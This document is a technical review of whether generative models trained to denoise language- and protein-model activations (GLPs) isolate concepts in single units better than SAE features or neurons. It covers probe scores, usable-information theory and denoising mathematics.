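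Both of the meta-neurons that Luo and colleagues describe are outside the middle blocks. The baseball unit, which scores 0.99, is in the first block. Its top three passages are about the first player from Curaçao to reach the Major Leagues, a winning run in the ninth inning, and baseball commissioner Bud Selig's views on steroid policy. The unit therefore also responds to ordinary prose about the game, which the task did not select for. A unit could do well on a list of athletes just by responding to a certain kind of name.

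The other unit, in block 4, is the best one for contradiction, a task in which each text consists of two sentences and the label records whether they contradict each other. The unit scores only 0.74. One of its top passages disputes Henry Kissinger's view of the lesson of Vietnam. Another says that the city of Surat is famous for polishing diamonds but has other attractions. In a third, someone who loves yellow makes an exception for pollen on the driveway.

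Luo and colleagues describe the pattern as expressions of disagreement, but the Surat passage contains no disagreement, since a city can polish diamonds and have other attractions. All three passages contain a contrast marked by the word "but". A unit that detects such contrasts would be some use for finding contradictions, because people often mark contradictions that way, but it would also miss many and raise false alarms. A score of 0.74 is about what one might expect from such a unit. If this unit does detect contrasts, it may well represent a single concept other than contradiction.

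### When a high score has another cause

A unit with a much higher score can also respond to something other than the concept named in the task. Kantamneni and colleagues show this with SAE features from Gemma-2-9B, Google's language model. They took the best single feature for each task and had a language model describe what activates it. Some descriptions fit the task, such as the one for the best basketball player feature, which has an AUC of 0.94 and responds to basketball teams and players. Others describe only a related clue. The best feature for fake news scores 0.97 and responds to conspiracy theories and secret organisations, and a feature that responds to questions beginning with "Why" scores 0.95 on recognising questions about causes.

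A single feature was the best predictor for four tasks, scoring between 0.99 and 1.00 on each. One of the tasks is about whether a text is short, and the other three are about the topics of news articles. Judged by a single-unit probe, the feature isolates those three topics almost perfectly. According to its description, it responds to mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it separates the examples by their length.

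Luo and colleagues used the same 113 tasks, so a meta-neuron that tracks length could score high on the same four. This could not account for the whole lead over MLP neurons, because even an extra 0.3 on each of the four tasks would raise the meta-neurons' average by only about 0.01. But clues like punctuation, question words and length are present in other tasks too, and all the units in the comparison can respond to them. Part of the meta-neurons' lead could come from detecting such clues more cleanly.

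One way to test what a unit detects is to change the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues had an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when they translated the test examples into French, because the feature had isolated the English phrase. Luo and colleagues report no tests of this kind, so their score of 0.87 means that one meta-neuron predicts the label well, on average, for examples like those it was chosen for.

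The scores carry even less information about selectivity. Luo and colleagues print top passages for only two of the 113 winning units, and they do not discuss whether any unit wins more than one task or scores well on tasks it did not win. Some of this could be checked without new data. The length feature looks like an excellent detector on each of its four tasks taken separately, and its lack of selectivity becomes obvious only when the four results are compared.

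## Is the information new, or gathered into fewer units?

The meta-neurons' lead disappears when a probe can use all the units of a representation at once. Luo and colleagues also ran such dense probes on the 113 tasks, and the probes' average AUCs appear here beside the scores for the best single unit.

| Representation | Llama 1B, all units | Llama 1B, best unit | Llama 8B, all units | Llama 8B, best unit |
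|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Host MLP neurons | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

When the probe can use every unit, the GLP only matches the residual stream, which is its input. The SAEs do worse, probably because their encoders set almost every feature to zero and so lose part of the activation. On Llama 8B, limiting the probe to one unit lowers the score by 0.17 for the residual stream and by only 0.07 for the GLP. Luo and colleagues conclude that the raw activations already contain these concepts in a distributed form, and that the GLP is better at localising them.

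### What a function of the activation can add

A GLP receives an activation, a noise level and random noise that has nothing to do with the text. Whatever a meta-neuron reveals about the text must therefore already be in the activation. The data processing inequality expresses this formally. If X is the activation, Y is a label such as "about baseball" and f is any function, then

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

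where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Adding noise cannot raise the left side above this limit. If Llama's middle layer kept no trace of which language a text was in, no GLP trained on that layer could recover it.

The inequality assumes a reader who can carry out any computation, however, and a probe is much more limited. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for limited readers. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic classifiers, and define the usable information as

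I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. Unlike mutual information, the difference between them can rise when we apply a function to X. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, although only the plain text helps a reader who cannot break the code. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, gives the more everyday example that embeddings (vectors that represent text) are easier to learn from than n-grams (short sequences of words).

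A single-unit probe uses only one unit, so a GLP can raise its score a lot without adding information. Suppose c is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, d is an unrelated property that is 1 or −1 equally often, and the host's two coordinates are c + d and c − d. Either coordinate alone has an AUC of 0.875, because a quarter of the positive-negative pairs tie. A dense probe can add the two coordinates, which gives 2c and an AUC of 1. If a GLP has a unit that computes this sum, that unit holds information the host spread across two coordinates, so the best single-unit score rises from 0.875 to 1 while the dense score stays at 1.

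A GLP could also help a dense probe. Suppose the coordinates are a and b, each 1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present exactly when they are equal. Together they determine whether the concept is present, but every weighted sum of them has an AUC of 0.5, and a logistic classifier cannot multiply its inputs. A meta-neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so it could compute the product ab, which identifies the concept perfectly. The dense score would then rise from 0.5 to 1.

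On Llama, the average dense score did not rise, so the single-unit gains seem to come from gathering existing information into fewer units. But the 113 tasks were not a sensitive test of whether a GLP can make hidden information accessible. Linear probes on the raw activations already scored 0.92 and 0.94, and some of the labels are wrong, so there was little room to improve. Concepts that linear probes fail to find would be a better test.

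Luo and colleagues also found that dense scores improve as GLPs train with more compute, most clearly on noisier inputs. This fits the same explanation, because a better-trained GLP loses or scrambles less of what the activation contained.

### The same question in a protein model

Hinjos and Urcelay examined concentration more directly. Their host, ESM-2, is a language model for proteins, which are chains of amino acids called residues. ESM-2 has one activation per residue, much as Llama has one per token. They trained GLPs on 500 million activations from the residual stream after layer 4 of a version with 8 million parameters, and on 100 million from after layer 18 of a version with 650 million parameters. An earlier project, InterPLM, had released SAEs for these same layers, so the comparison uses the same activations for both methods.

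The concepts come from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the residues that belong to known structures or have known functions. Examples include the zinc finger, a small fold that holds a zinc ion, and the disulfide bond, a link between two sulphur-containing residues. Hinjos and Urcelay fixed a list of 110 annotations before they ran any probe and without looking at the GLPs' output, so they could not choose concepts that suited meta-neurons. They left out rare annotations and those that only name the amino acid, which are trivial to predict. Domains and motifs, which are recognisable stretches that recur in many proteins, make up 92 of the 110, so the averages mostly describe them.

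The team used half of the evaluation proteins to choose and train the probes, and the other half to test them. About 98% of the evaluation proteins also occur in UniRef50, the source of the GLPs' training data, so the team removed them all from that data. Their evolutionary relatives may have remained. But the SAEs were also trained on UniRef50, and the paper mentions no similar exclusion for them, so any remaining leak is unlikely to favour the GLPs.

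The negatives come from the same proteins as the positives, to keep a unit from scoring well just by recognising whole proteins. This control is weaker when an annotation covers very different shares of different proteins. Suppose it covers 80% of one protein and 20% of another of the same length, and a unit fires on every residue of the first and none of the second. If we pool the residues, the unit has an AUC of 0.80, even though it doesn't distinguish between residues within either protein. All four kinds of unit could gain from this, so it affects their absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

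### One unit per annotation

The table gives the mean test AUC over the 110 annotations, along with the number of annotations on which the best meta-neuron beats each alternative.

| Unit | ESM-2-8M | Meta-neuron wins | ESM-2-650M | Meta-neuron wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 | | 0.932 | |
| SAE feature | 0.845 | 104 | 0.872 | 105 |
| Host MLP neuron | 0.877 | 92 | 0.850 | 109 |
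| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.833 | 106 | 0.872 | 102 |

Hinjos and Urcelay ran paired tests across the annotations and found that the meta-neurons' lead over every alternative was statistically significant on both hosts. The Llama study did not include such tests. The 110 annotations are not independent trials, because some are closely related, such as the first, second, third and fourth zinc finger in a protein, but 109 wins out of 110 still cannot plausibly be luck. However, the search covered meta-neurons at three noise levels, which gave it more candidates than it had for the other kinds of unit.

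On the smaller model, the host's MLP neurons come closest to the meta-neurons, scoring only 0.026 lower, but their score falls on the larger model while all the others rise. Nine annotations for chemical changes to a residue account for about half of this fall. One of them is N-linked glycosylation, the attachment of a sugar to the amino acid asparagine. The best MLP neuron for it scores 0.985 on the smaller host and 0.701 on the larger one, while the best meta-neuron scores 0.989 and 0.993. The larger host must still represent this modification, since the meta-neuron has no other source for it. But no single MLP neuron in that layer represents it well any more, and the GLP gathers it into one unit again. The SAE does nearly as well, at 0.976.

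For some concepts, even meta-neurons are poor detectors. The best one for helices, the spiral stretches found in most proteins, scores 0.782 on the smaller host and 0.644 on the larger one, where an MLP neuron does almost as well at 0.638. Hinjos and Urcelay report no dense probes, so we can't tell how much of the information about helices is spread over other units and how much is missing from the layer.

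### Properties of whole proteins

The lead is less general for continuous properties. Hinjos and Urcelay computed ten of them from each protein's sequence, including water-repelling tendency, molecular weight and electric charge. They averaged each unit over all the residues of a protein, then compared how this average and each property ranked the proteins. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 0 when the two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

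| Unit | ESM-2-8M, mean ρ | ESM-2-650M, mean ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.669 | 0.555 |
| SAE feature | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Host MLP neuron | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.478 | 0.373 |

On the smaller host, the GLP's meta-neurons beat SAE features on eight of the ten properties. On the larger one, the SAE is slightly ahead on average, but the intervals overlap and the results vary widely by property. The SAE leads 0.799 to 0.610 on one property, the GLP leads 0.684 to 0.562 on another, and the two are within 0.02 of each other on four.

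The GLP for the larger host had a fifth of the training data, which may have hurt it. But every kind of unit scores lower in the larger host, so that host probably spreads these properties across more units. The SAE's score drops the least. Many of the properties depend on how often certain amino acids occur, and if an SAE feature fires on a few amino acids, its average over a protein would reflect how often they occur. That would make SAE features well suited to this task, though nobody has checked whether this explains the smaller drop.

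### Is the concept already in the SAE?

Hinjos and Urcelay then tried to disprove that meta-neurons hold something the SAE lacks. For each annotation on which the meta-neuron had beaten the best SAE feature, they used regression to predict the meta-neuron's value from all 10,240 SAE features. They also trained a joint probe to predict the annotation itself from up to 20 SAE features.

Both tests use the SAE as their reference. A meta-neuron cannot contain more information about an annotation than the host's activation, but it could contain information that the SAE lost. If the SAE had failed both tests completely, that would have suggested that the SAE had lost the information, not that ESM-2 lacked it.

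The regression predicts most of a typical meta-neuron's variance on held-out data, with a median R² of 0.76 on the smaller host and 0.73 on the larger one. A typical winning meta-neuron is therefore largely a weighted sum of SAE features. Some of the remaining variance must come from the random noise that the program mixes in before it reads a meta-neuron, which no regression on SAE features could predict.

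But a high R² does not guarantee that the regression predicts the variation that tracks the concept. Suppose an annotation applies to 1% of residues and raises a meta-neuron by 5 there, while unrelated causes make the unit vary across all residues with a standard deviation of 1. The unit would detect the annotation almost perfectly, but the annotation would account for only 0.25 of the unit's total variance of 1.25. A regression that reproduced all the unrelated variation and missed the annotation would still have an R² of 0.80.

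The joint probe addresses this weakness because it has to predict the annotation. Hinjos and Urcelay ranked the SAE features by difference in averages, as they did to shortlist units for single-unit probes, and trained joint probes on the top 2, 5, 10 and 20. They recorded the size of the smallest of these sets whose probe matched the meta-neuron's AUC.

| SAE features needed | ESM-2-8M | ESM-2-650M |
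|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| No match with 20 | 10 | 4 |

Twenty SAE features were enough to do as well as the meta-neuron on 94 of 104 annotations for the smaller host and 101 of 105 for the larger one. For these annotations, the SAE contains the necessary information, but no single feature holds it all. Hinjos and Urcelay therefore describe the meta-neurons' advantage as mostly concentration rather than new information.

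Two detectors can have the same AUC and still make different mistakes, so a match does not prove that they use the same information. The SH2 domain, which binds to other proteins, is a likely example. On the smaller host, ten SAE features match its meta-neuron's AUC of 0.834, but the regression explains only 17% of that unit's variance, so much of the unit's response is not a linear combination of SAE features.

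The joint probe also has the advantage of learning from the curators' labels how to weight up to 20 features. The GLP formed its combination during training without labels, which were used only afterwards to pick out the unit. A match therefore doesn't mean the two representations are equally convenient. It also doesn't show that the SAE as a whole keeps as much information as the GLP, because the test compares many SAE features with one meta-neuron. On Llama, where both could use all their units, the SAEs did clearly worse.

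### The concepts that the SAE did not match

Most of the remaining cases fall short by very little. The median shortfall is 0.0035 on the smaller host and 0.0041 on the larger one, so Hinjos and Urcelay call them near-misses. Such a miss can mean little. For disulfide bonds on the smaller host, the regression explains 96% of the variance of the winning meta-neuron, but that unit has an AUC of 0.997, so even an excellent joint probe could fall short. On the larger host, two SAE features are enough for disulfide bonds.

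There is one much larger gap on each host. On the smaller host, it occurs for the annotation "proton acceptor", a residue that takes up a proton during the reaction an enzyme speeds up. The joint probe scores about 0.63, which is 0.171 below the meta-neuron's 0.803. The best single SAE feature for this annotation scores 0.715, so the joint probe must have missed information that was in the SAE, perhaps because its ranking of features by average difference left the best one out of the top 20. One raw coordinate of the residual stream scores 0.817, higher than the meta-neuron, so the GLP did not improve on its input here.

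The largest gap on the larger host is harder to dismiss. For the first RNA recognition motif in proteins that often have several, the meta-neuron scores 0.932, the joint probe about 0.88 and the best SAE feature 0.761. A good detector has to rank the first motif above later copies in the same protein, so it probably needs to combine the type of motif with its position. A meta-neuron can combine them by multiplication, which a linear probe on SAE features cannot do. Here the GLP may make information accessible that such a probe cannot use, although 20 better-chosen features might also close the gap.

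Hinjos and Urcelay point out that the large gap occurs on a different annotation in each host, so they do not think there is a concept the SAE cannot represent. This is reasonable for SAEs in general, but each host has its own SAE, so one could still lack something that the other has.

### What concentration is useful for

Concentration matters most when the reader is a person. Someone can look at the passages that activate one unit and form an idea of what it detects, but can't do much with a list of 4,096 probe weights. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a GLP increases the information a person can use, even though it adds no information to the activation.

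The benefit is less clear for monitoring a known concept. Suppose a company wants to flag texts on a certain topic as Llama 8B processes them. It needs labelled examples to find the right meta-neuron, and it could use the same examples to train a dense probe on the raw activations. On average over Luo and colleagues' tasks, the dense probe misranks 6% of positive-negative pairs and the best meta-neuron misranks 13%. The dense probe also takes far less compute, since it only needs a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, whereas the GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters. The meta-neuron would, however, be easier to inspect after a false alarm.

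Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on 16 or 128 SAE features brought no average improvement over ordinary methods when they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. An improvement with scarce labels would have been plausible, since a probe on a few good units has less to learn. GLPs might do better than SAEs because they concentrate concepts more strongly and lose less of the activation, but neither GLP study tested them with few or noisy labels.

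A feature that detects a concept cleanly may not be good for controlling it. When Hinjos and Urcelay increased the activation of the SAE feature that best detected zinc fingers, the resulting proteins contained no complete zinc finger.

Concentration could be more valuable for finding concepts that nobody has labelled. A dense probe needs labels, whereas a researcher can go through a GLP's units one at a time and look at what activates each. But this search depends on selectivity, since a unit that responds to both baseball and chess would be hard to interpret. The dense probes, the regression and the joint probe don't show how many meta-neurons respond to unrelated concepts in this way.

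## Why might learning to remove noise give each concept its own unit?

Luo and colleagues report that GLPs with lower training losses have units that predict concepts better, but they don't prove why. They come closest to an explanation when they compare the added noise to the sparse bottleneck of an SAE. They make this comparison because a GLP has to use what it has learned about typical activations to reconstruct the details that the noise hides.

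If concepts are rare and each has its own direction, the most accurate way to remove noise from an activation is to work out which concepts are present. A network that learns to do this may therefore give each concept its own unit. The mathematics behind this hypothesis is simple and exact for idealised activations, but neither GLP study tests whether it explains the units of a real GLP.

### Predicting the noise means estimating the activation

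A GLP receives z = (1 − t)x + t·e and has to predict e − x. Solving the first equation for e and subtracting x gives

e − x = (z − x)/t.

The GLP knows z and t, so the clean activation x is the only unknown. Because the squared error is lowest when the network predicts an average, the best possible prediction is

(z − E[x|z])/t,

where E[x|z] is the average of all the clean activations that could have produced z, weighted by how probable each one is. This average is called the posterior mean. A GLP that predicts e − x well must therefore have a good estimate of the posterior mean, whether or not any part of the network represents it explicitly.

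The posterior mean also describes the density. If p_t(z) is the probability density of activations with noise level t, then

E[x|z] = (z + t²·∇log p_t(z))/(1 − t).

The gradient ∇log p_t(z), called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, 2011) links training a network to remove noise with learning the score. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) relates the score to the local mean of the data. Intuitively, the network moves a noisy point towards the average of the real examples around it. Since the score at every point determines the density up to a constant factor, a network that removes noise perfectly also models the density perfectly.

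### A single rare concept

Suppose an activation can contain only one concept, which is present with probability p. The activation is a·w when the concept is present and zero otherwise, where w is a direction of length 1 and a is the concept's strength. The network receives only z, the activation plus noise.

All the useful information is in the reading y = w·z, because the other directions contain only noise. If the concept is absent, y has mean 0 and standard deviation t. If it is present, the mean is (1 − t)a and the standard deviation is the same. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the concept is present are

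log(p/(1 − p)) + [(1 − t)a·y − (1 − t)²a²/2]/t².

The probability q that the concept is present is the sigmoid of the log-odds, 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), and the posterior mean is q·a·w. The log-odds are a multiple of w·z plus a constant, which is what a single neuron computes before its nonlinearity. So the best noise remover needs only one hidden unit here. That unit's weights point along w, and its bias is negative if the concept is present less than half the time.

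For example, suppose the concept is present in 1% of activations, with a strength of 4. At t = 0.5 the log-odds are 8y − 12.6. The average reading when the concept is present is 2, which gives a probability of 0.97, while a reading of zero gives about 3 in a million. The probability passes one half at a reading of 1.57, so the unit stays close to zero for most activations and responds only to unusually high readings.

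The table shows how this changes with the noise level. The last two columns give the squared error in predicting e − x along w, first for a network limited to weighted sums of z and a constant, then for one that uses the sigmoid unit.

| t | Log-odds | Average reading if present | Probability at that reading | Error without the unit | Error with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 360y − 653 | 3.6 | over 0.999 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
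| 0.5 | 8y − 12.6 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.49y − 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At t = 0.1, the average readings with and without the concept are 36 standard deviations of noise apart, so the unit is almost always either fully on or fully off. At t = 0.9, the average reading when the concept is present raises the concept's probability only from 1% to 1.1%, so the unit hardly helps.

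Low noise looks like the best condition for learning such a unit in the table only because nothing else varies along w. If the rest of the activation adds Gaussian variation with a variance of 1 in that direction, the unit lowers the error by 0.055 at t = 0.5, but by only 0.0015 at t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at t = 0.9. With little noise, the network can leave z almost unchanged and be nearly right whether or not the concept is present, and with a lot of noise, it can't detect the concept. Most of the training pressure to detect concepts should therefore come from intermediate noise levels. A GLP uses the same weights at every level, so a detector it learns around t = 0.5 could still work when researchers read the meta-neurons at t = 0.1.

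Real meta-neurons differ from this ideal unit in two important ways. In a GLP, the noise level multiplies the weighted sum that acts as the gate. This can change how steeply the unit responds, as the changing slope in the table requires, but it can't move the threshold by itself. Luo and colleagues' formula for a meta-neuron also has no bias term, so the negative bias would have to come from elsewhere in the network, for instance from a coordinate that hardly changes between activations.

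The network helps a single-unit probe by having a unit that reads w, whereas a host coordinate usually reads a mixture of w and other directions. A dense probe can learn w from labels, but a GLP would have to learn it from the shape of the distribution. The threshold doesn't directly improve the single-unit probe's score, because the sigmoid rises steadily with y and so ranks the examples exactly as y does, giving the same AUC.

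### Why the concepts have to be sparse

If a second concept is independent of the first, and its direction w₂ is perpendicular to the first concept's direction w₁, the posterior mean is the sum of two terms, q₁·a·w₁ + q₂·a·w₂. Each probability depends only on the reading along its own direction, so two units are enough, one for each concept.

Suppose a network instead uses two mixed units that read along (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2. At t = 0.5, the first mixed unit has an average reading of 1.41 whichever of the two concepts is present, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two mixed readings together still contain all the information, and adding them recovers the reading along w₁. But adding them no longer recovers it once each has passed through its own nonlinearity. The simplest solution is to apply the nonlinearities to the readings along w₁ and w₂. This gets more complicated when the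 concepts' directions overlap, and a deep network could also separate the mixture in a later layer.

If the activations were Gaussian, there would be no such reason to prefer separate units. For a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the posterior mean is

E[x|z] = (1 − t)Σ((1 − t)²Σ + t²I)⁻¹z,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a fixed matrix multiplied by z. A network can compute it with linear units, which can be rotated as freely as the coordinates of the residual stream, so nothing in the loss would favour a unit for each concept.

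The best estimate for a Gaussian shrinks every reading by the same proportion, whereas the estimate for the rare concept from the example removes small readings and keeps large ones. The rare concept has a variance of about 0.16 along w. For a Gaussian with mean zero and that variance, the best estimate at t = 0.5 is 0.27 times the reading, so a reading of 2 gives 0.55 and a reading of 0.5 gives 0.14. For the rare concept, the same readings give 3.87 and less than 0.001.

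The hypothesis therefore depends on concepts being usually absent but strong when present, which makes their distribution far from Gaussian. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals such as several voices in a recording, depends on the same property, because it can recover independent sources from their mixtures only if at most one is Gaussian. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen used this idea to remove noise in a method called sparse code shrinkage. It finds directions along which the data are sparse, then shrinks small values along them to nearly zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

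*Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck* (2016) describes a small experiment in which models encoded image patches made of bars, with Gaussian noise added, while preserving information about the clean patches. Only the model that assumed sparse responses recovered the individual bars. Its advantage on the task looked small, which the paper compares with the small improvement that sparse coding makes to the log-likelihood of natural image patches. Models that differ only modestly in how well they fit the data can therefore differ greatly in what their units represent.

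### Concepts that occur together

In the two-concept example, the concepts were independent, but real concepts often occur together. Suppose the first concept is baseball, and the activation also contains clear evidence of another concept that raises the probability of baseball from 1% to 50%. At t = 0.5, the log-odds change from 8y − 12.6 to 8y − 8, so a reading of 1.3 along the baseball direction now implies a 92% probability of baseball, up from 10%. To use this other evidence, the best baseball unit would read more than one direction. It could then predict baseball better than w·z does, but it would also respond somewhat to the other concept.

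*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten et al., 2026) studies such dependencies in a diffusion model simple enough to understand from its parameters. The model represents an image as a sum of learned patterns. To find the strength of each pattern, it starts with the match between the pattern and the noisy image, subtracts the influence of other patterns and a bias that depends on the noise level, and applies a ReLU. It repeats this until the strengths settle. Each step resembles the ideal unit for one concept, but also has connections to other units.

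Yun and colleagues trained the model to remove noise from photographs of natural scenes, and its patterns became short edges at particular positions and angles. Connections that strengthened aligned edges let it recover long contours from very noisy images. It removed noise far better than standard sparse coding, which treats the patterns as independent. A large fraction of its units had no direct connection to the image and responded only to other units. However, the model also had a built-in preference for sparse values, so these results don't show that training to remove noise would produce sparse units by itself.

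### Adding noise to a simple network

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues tested that more directly in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023). They trained an autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to remove Gaussian noise that they had added to the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, or to a list of 256 numbers that another network had computed from each photograph. They did not penalise neurons for being active.

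Adding more noise made fewer neurons respond to each input. The neurons' biases became negative, as in the one-concept example. Almost all the neurons still responded to some inputs, so the network had not stopped using most of them. When the inputs were images and the noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.3, many neurons learned to detect edges or small spots, much like cells in the early stages of biological vision.

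Bricken and colleagues derive three pressures from the way noise passes through a ReLU:

- A neuron that is far below its threshold blocks the noise completely, so it should be off by default.
- A neuron that has to respond should rise well above its threshold, so that noise rarely turns it off. Larger weights alone don't help, because they amplify the noise as well.
- Two active neurons with similar weights pick up the same noise, and their errors add up. They should therefore respond to different features of the data.

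The last of these is the most relevant to GLPs, because it offers an explanation of why neurons would specialise. An older approximation for small amounts of noise predicts only that slight changes in the network's input should change its output little. Bricken and colleagues found that training with a direct penalty on such output changes produced neither sparse neurons nor edge detectors.

The sparsity remained after they gradually removed the noise. It also appeared in a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, when they added noise before each of its three MLP layers during training on Wikipedia text. Noise of standard deviation 3 reduced the share of active neurons from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, without significantly reducing performance.

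But noise doesn't always make neurons sparse. Networks with sigmoid or tanh functions did not become sparse, because these functions are flat at both ends, so a neuron can block noise by being strongly on as well as off. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, did produce sparse neurons. SiLU has a similar shape to GELU, but Bricken and colleagues did not test gated units like meta-neurons. The training algorithm also mattered. On the lists of 256 numbers, plain stochastic gradient descent could find a solution in which about half the neurons were active and the biases had not changed.

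*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) trained a convolutional autoencoder with 128 filters on images. The filters learned recognisable features only when noise was added. With noise of standard deviation 1, training became unstable after about 120 passes through the data, and half as much noise gave the best stable features. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, also added noise inside the network. They found that noise could make units sparser and less correlated, but could also spread information across them. Spreading information helps protect it when any single unit may be unreliable, but works against giving each concept its own unit. GLPs have noise only in their input, so this pressure should be weaker.

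These experiments support the idea that noise can make units sparse and specialised. They are weaker evidence about human concepts, since an edge at a certain angle is very different from a concept like baseball. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might reduce polysemanticity, but they do not test their GPT-2 neurons for concepts.

### Sparse channels in an image denoiser

In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (2025), Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli looked for more complex features in a deeper network. They trained it to remove noise from about 1.2 million small ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. In this network, a UNet, several encoder blocks reduce the image to a coarse grid, a middle block processes the grid, and decoder blocks restore the full size. The middle block has 512 channels, each of which responds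 to the same feature at every position in the grid. The researchers averaged each channel over all positions to get one number per channel.

They measured sparsity with the participation ratio,

(Σ|vᵢ|)²/(d·Σvᵢ²),

where v is the list of d channel averages. If k channels are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is k/d. The ratio rose within the encoder blocks and fell sharply within the middle and decoder blocks. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder extracts possible features of the image and the later blocks suppress those that mostly carry noise. The output of the middle block had a ratio of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, equivalent to between 100 and 150 equally active channels.

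They then calculated the same ratio for each channel across about 50,000 images. The channels fell into two groups. Some responded to most images and seemed to represent general properties such as brightness or a scene's layout. Others responded to only a small fraction of images. The images that most strongly activated four of these selective channels showed, respectively, regular grids, birds on branches, cylindrical objects that filled the frame, and dogs' faces.

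This analysis covers each unit's responses to a whole dataset, so it comes closer to testing selectivity than a single-unit probe does. But a channel that responds to 1% of images could be responding to two unrelated things that each appear in 0.5% of images, and looking at the few images that activate it most can't rule that out.

The channels' patterns also only partly match human categories. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues grouped images with similar channel averages, the groups were better separated than the labelled ImageNet classes. But one group contained many kinds of round objects, and dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed. They conclude that the patterns useful for estimating the score are not object identities. This follows from the training objective, because information about a dog's pose helps a network restore more of the image than information about its breed.

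A GLP should likewise learn whatever patterns help it remove noise, whether or not people have names for them. Its advantage over an image denoiser may be that its data are already closer to human concepts. Two photographs of the same breed can differ in almost every pixel, but a language model may use similar activations for very different sentences about baseball. If so, the host organises the activations by meaning, and learning to remove noise only helps the GLP find that organisation.

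Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied a single denoiser and did not compare it with the same network trained for another purpose, so we can't tell how much of the sparsity comes from learning to remove noise and how much from the architecture, which also uses ReLU.

### The host is a density model too

A network can also develop a concept unit without noise in its input. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They used its units to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on a single unit classified 92.30% of them correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The single unit's values formed two clear groups, one for each sentiment.

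The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1, the network produced positive reviews, and at −1 it produced negative ones, though these sometimes included a positive sentence. Radford was later a senior author on the paper that introduced GLPs.

The sentiment unit is an early example of a density model isolating a concept. A network that predicts each byte from the ones before it is a density model because the product of its predictions gives the probability of any text. But Llama does the same with tokens. If learning a distribution were enough to give each concept its own unit, Llama's neurons should already separate concepts, and a GLP would have little to improve.

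Some of Llama's neurons do isolate concepts, judging by their single-unit scores. Sentiment may also be an unusually favourable case. Almost every product review has a sentiment, and it affects much of what the reviewer writes next, so tracking it precisely greatly helps a network trained only on reviews. Llama has to predict text of every kind, and most of its concepts matter only occasionally.

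A more important difference is that Llama models text, while the GLP models Llama's middle-layer activations. Llama's training loss depends on the middle layer only through the final predictions, so any arrangement of concepts that the later layers can use is good enough. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) reviews evidence that neural networks do store concepts in superposition. The GLP's loss, however, increases with an error in any direction of the activation vector, even if that error would not change Llama's next token.

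Llama also receives clean text. Its features interfere with each other, but training can arrange them so that the interference does little damage. Training can't do the same with random noise, which affects every direction and differs each time. A GLP therefore has more to gain from units that stay off until there is strong evidence for a concept. The GPT-2 experiment supports this explanation. Bricken and colleagues added noise but still trained the language model to predict text, and its own neurons became sparser. This suggests that noise contributes to the effect separately from learning a distribution.

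A GLP may also separate concepts better because it has more units. The GLP for Llama 8B has nearly seven times as many meta-neurons as the host's middle layer has MLP neurons. Those MLP neurons have to compute what the layer adds to the residual stream, while all the meta-neurons help model the result. A GLP could therefore give more concepts a unit each, and the extra units might help even a network of the same size trained without noise.

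## How would a density model deal with superposition?

Giving each concept its own unit is simplest when the concepts' directions are perpendicular. In superposition the directions overlap, so a unit that reads along one concept's direction also picks up some of the others. A density model might overcome this because it has more units than the host has dimensions, because it learns how often features occur, or because it has several layers to infer what an activation contains.

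### Why the host packs features together

Elhage and colleagues analyse a network that has two features but only one number to store them in. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or store one as positive values and the other as negative values, so that the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, always at strength 1.

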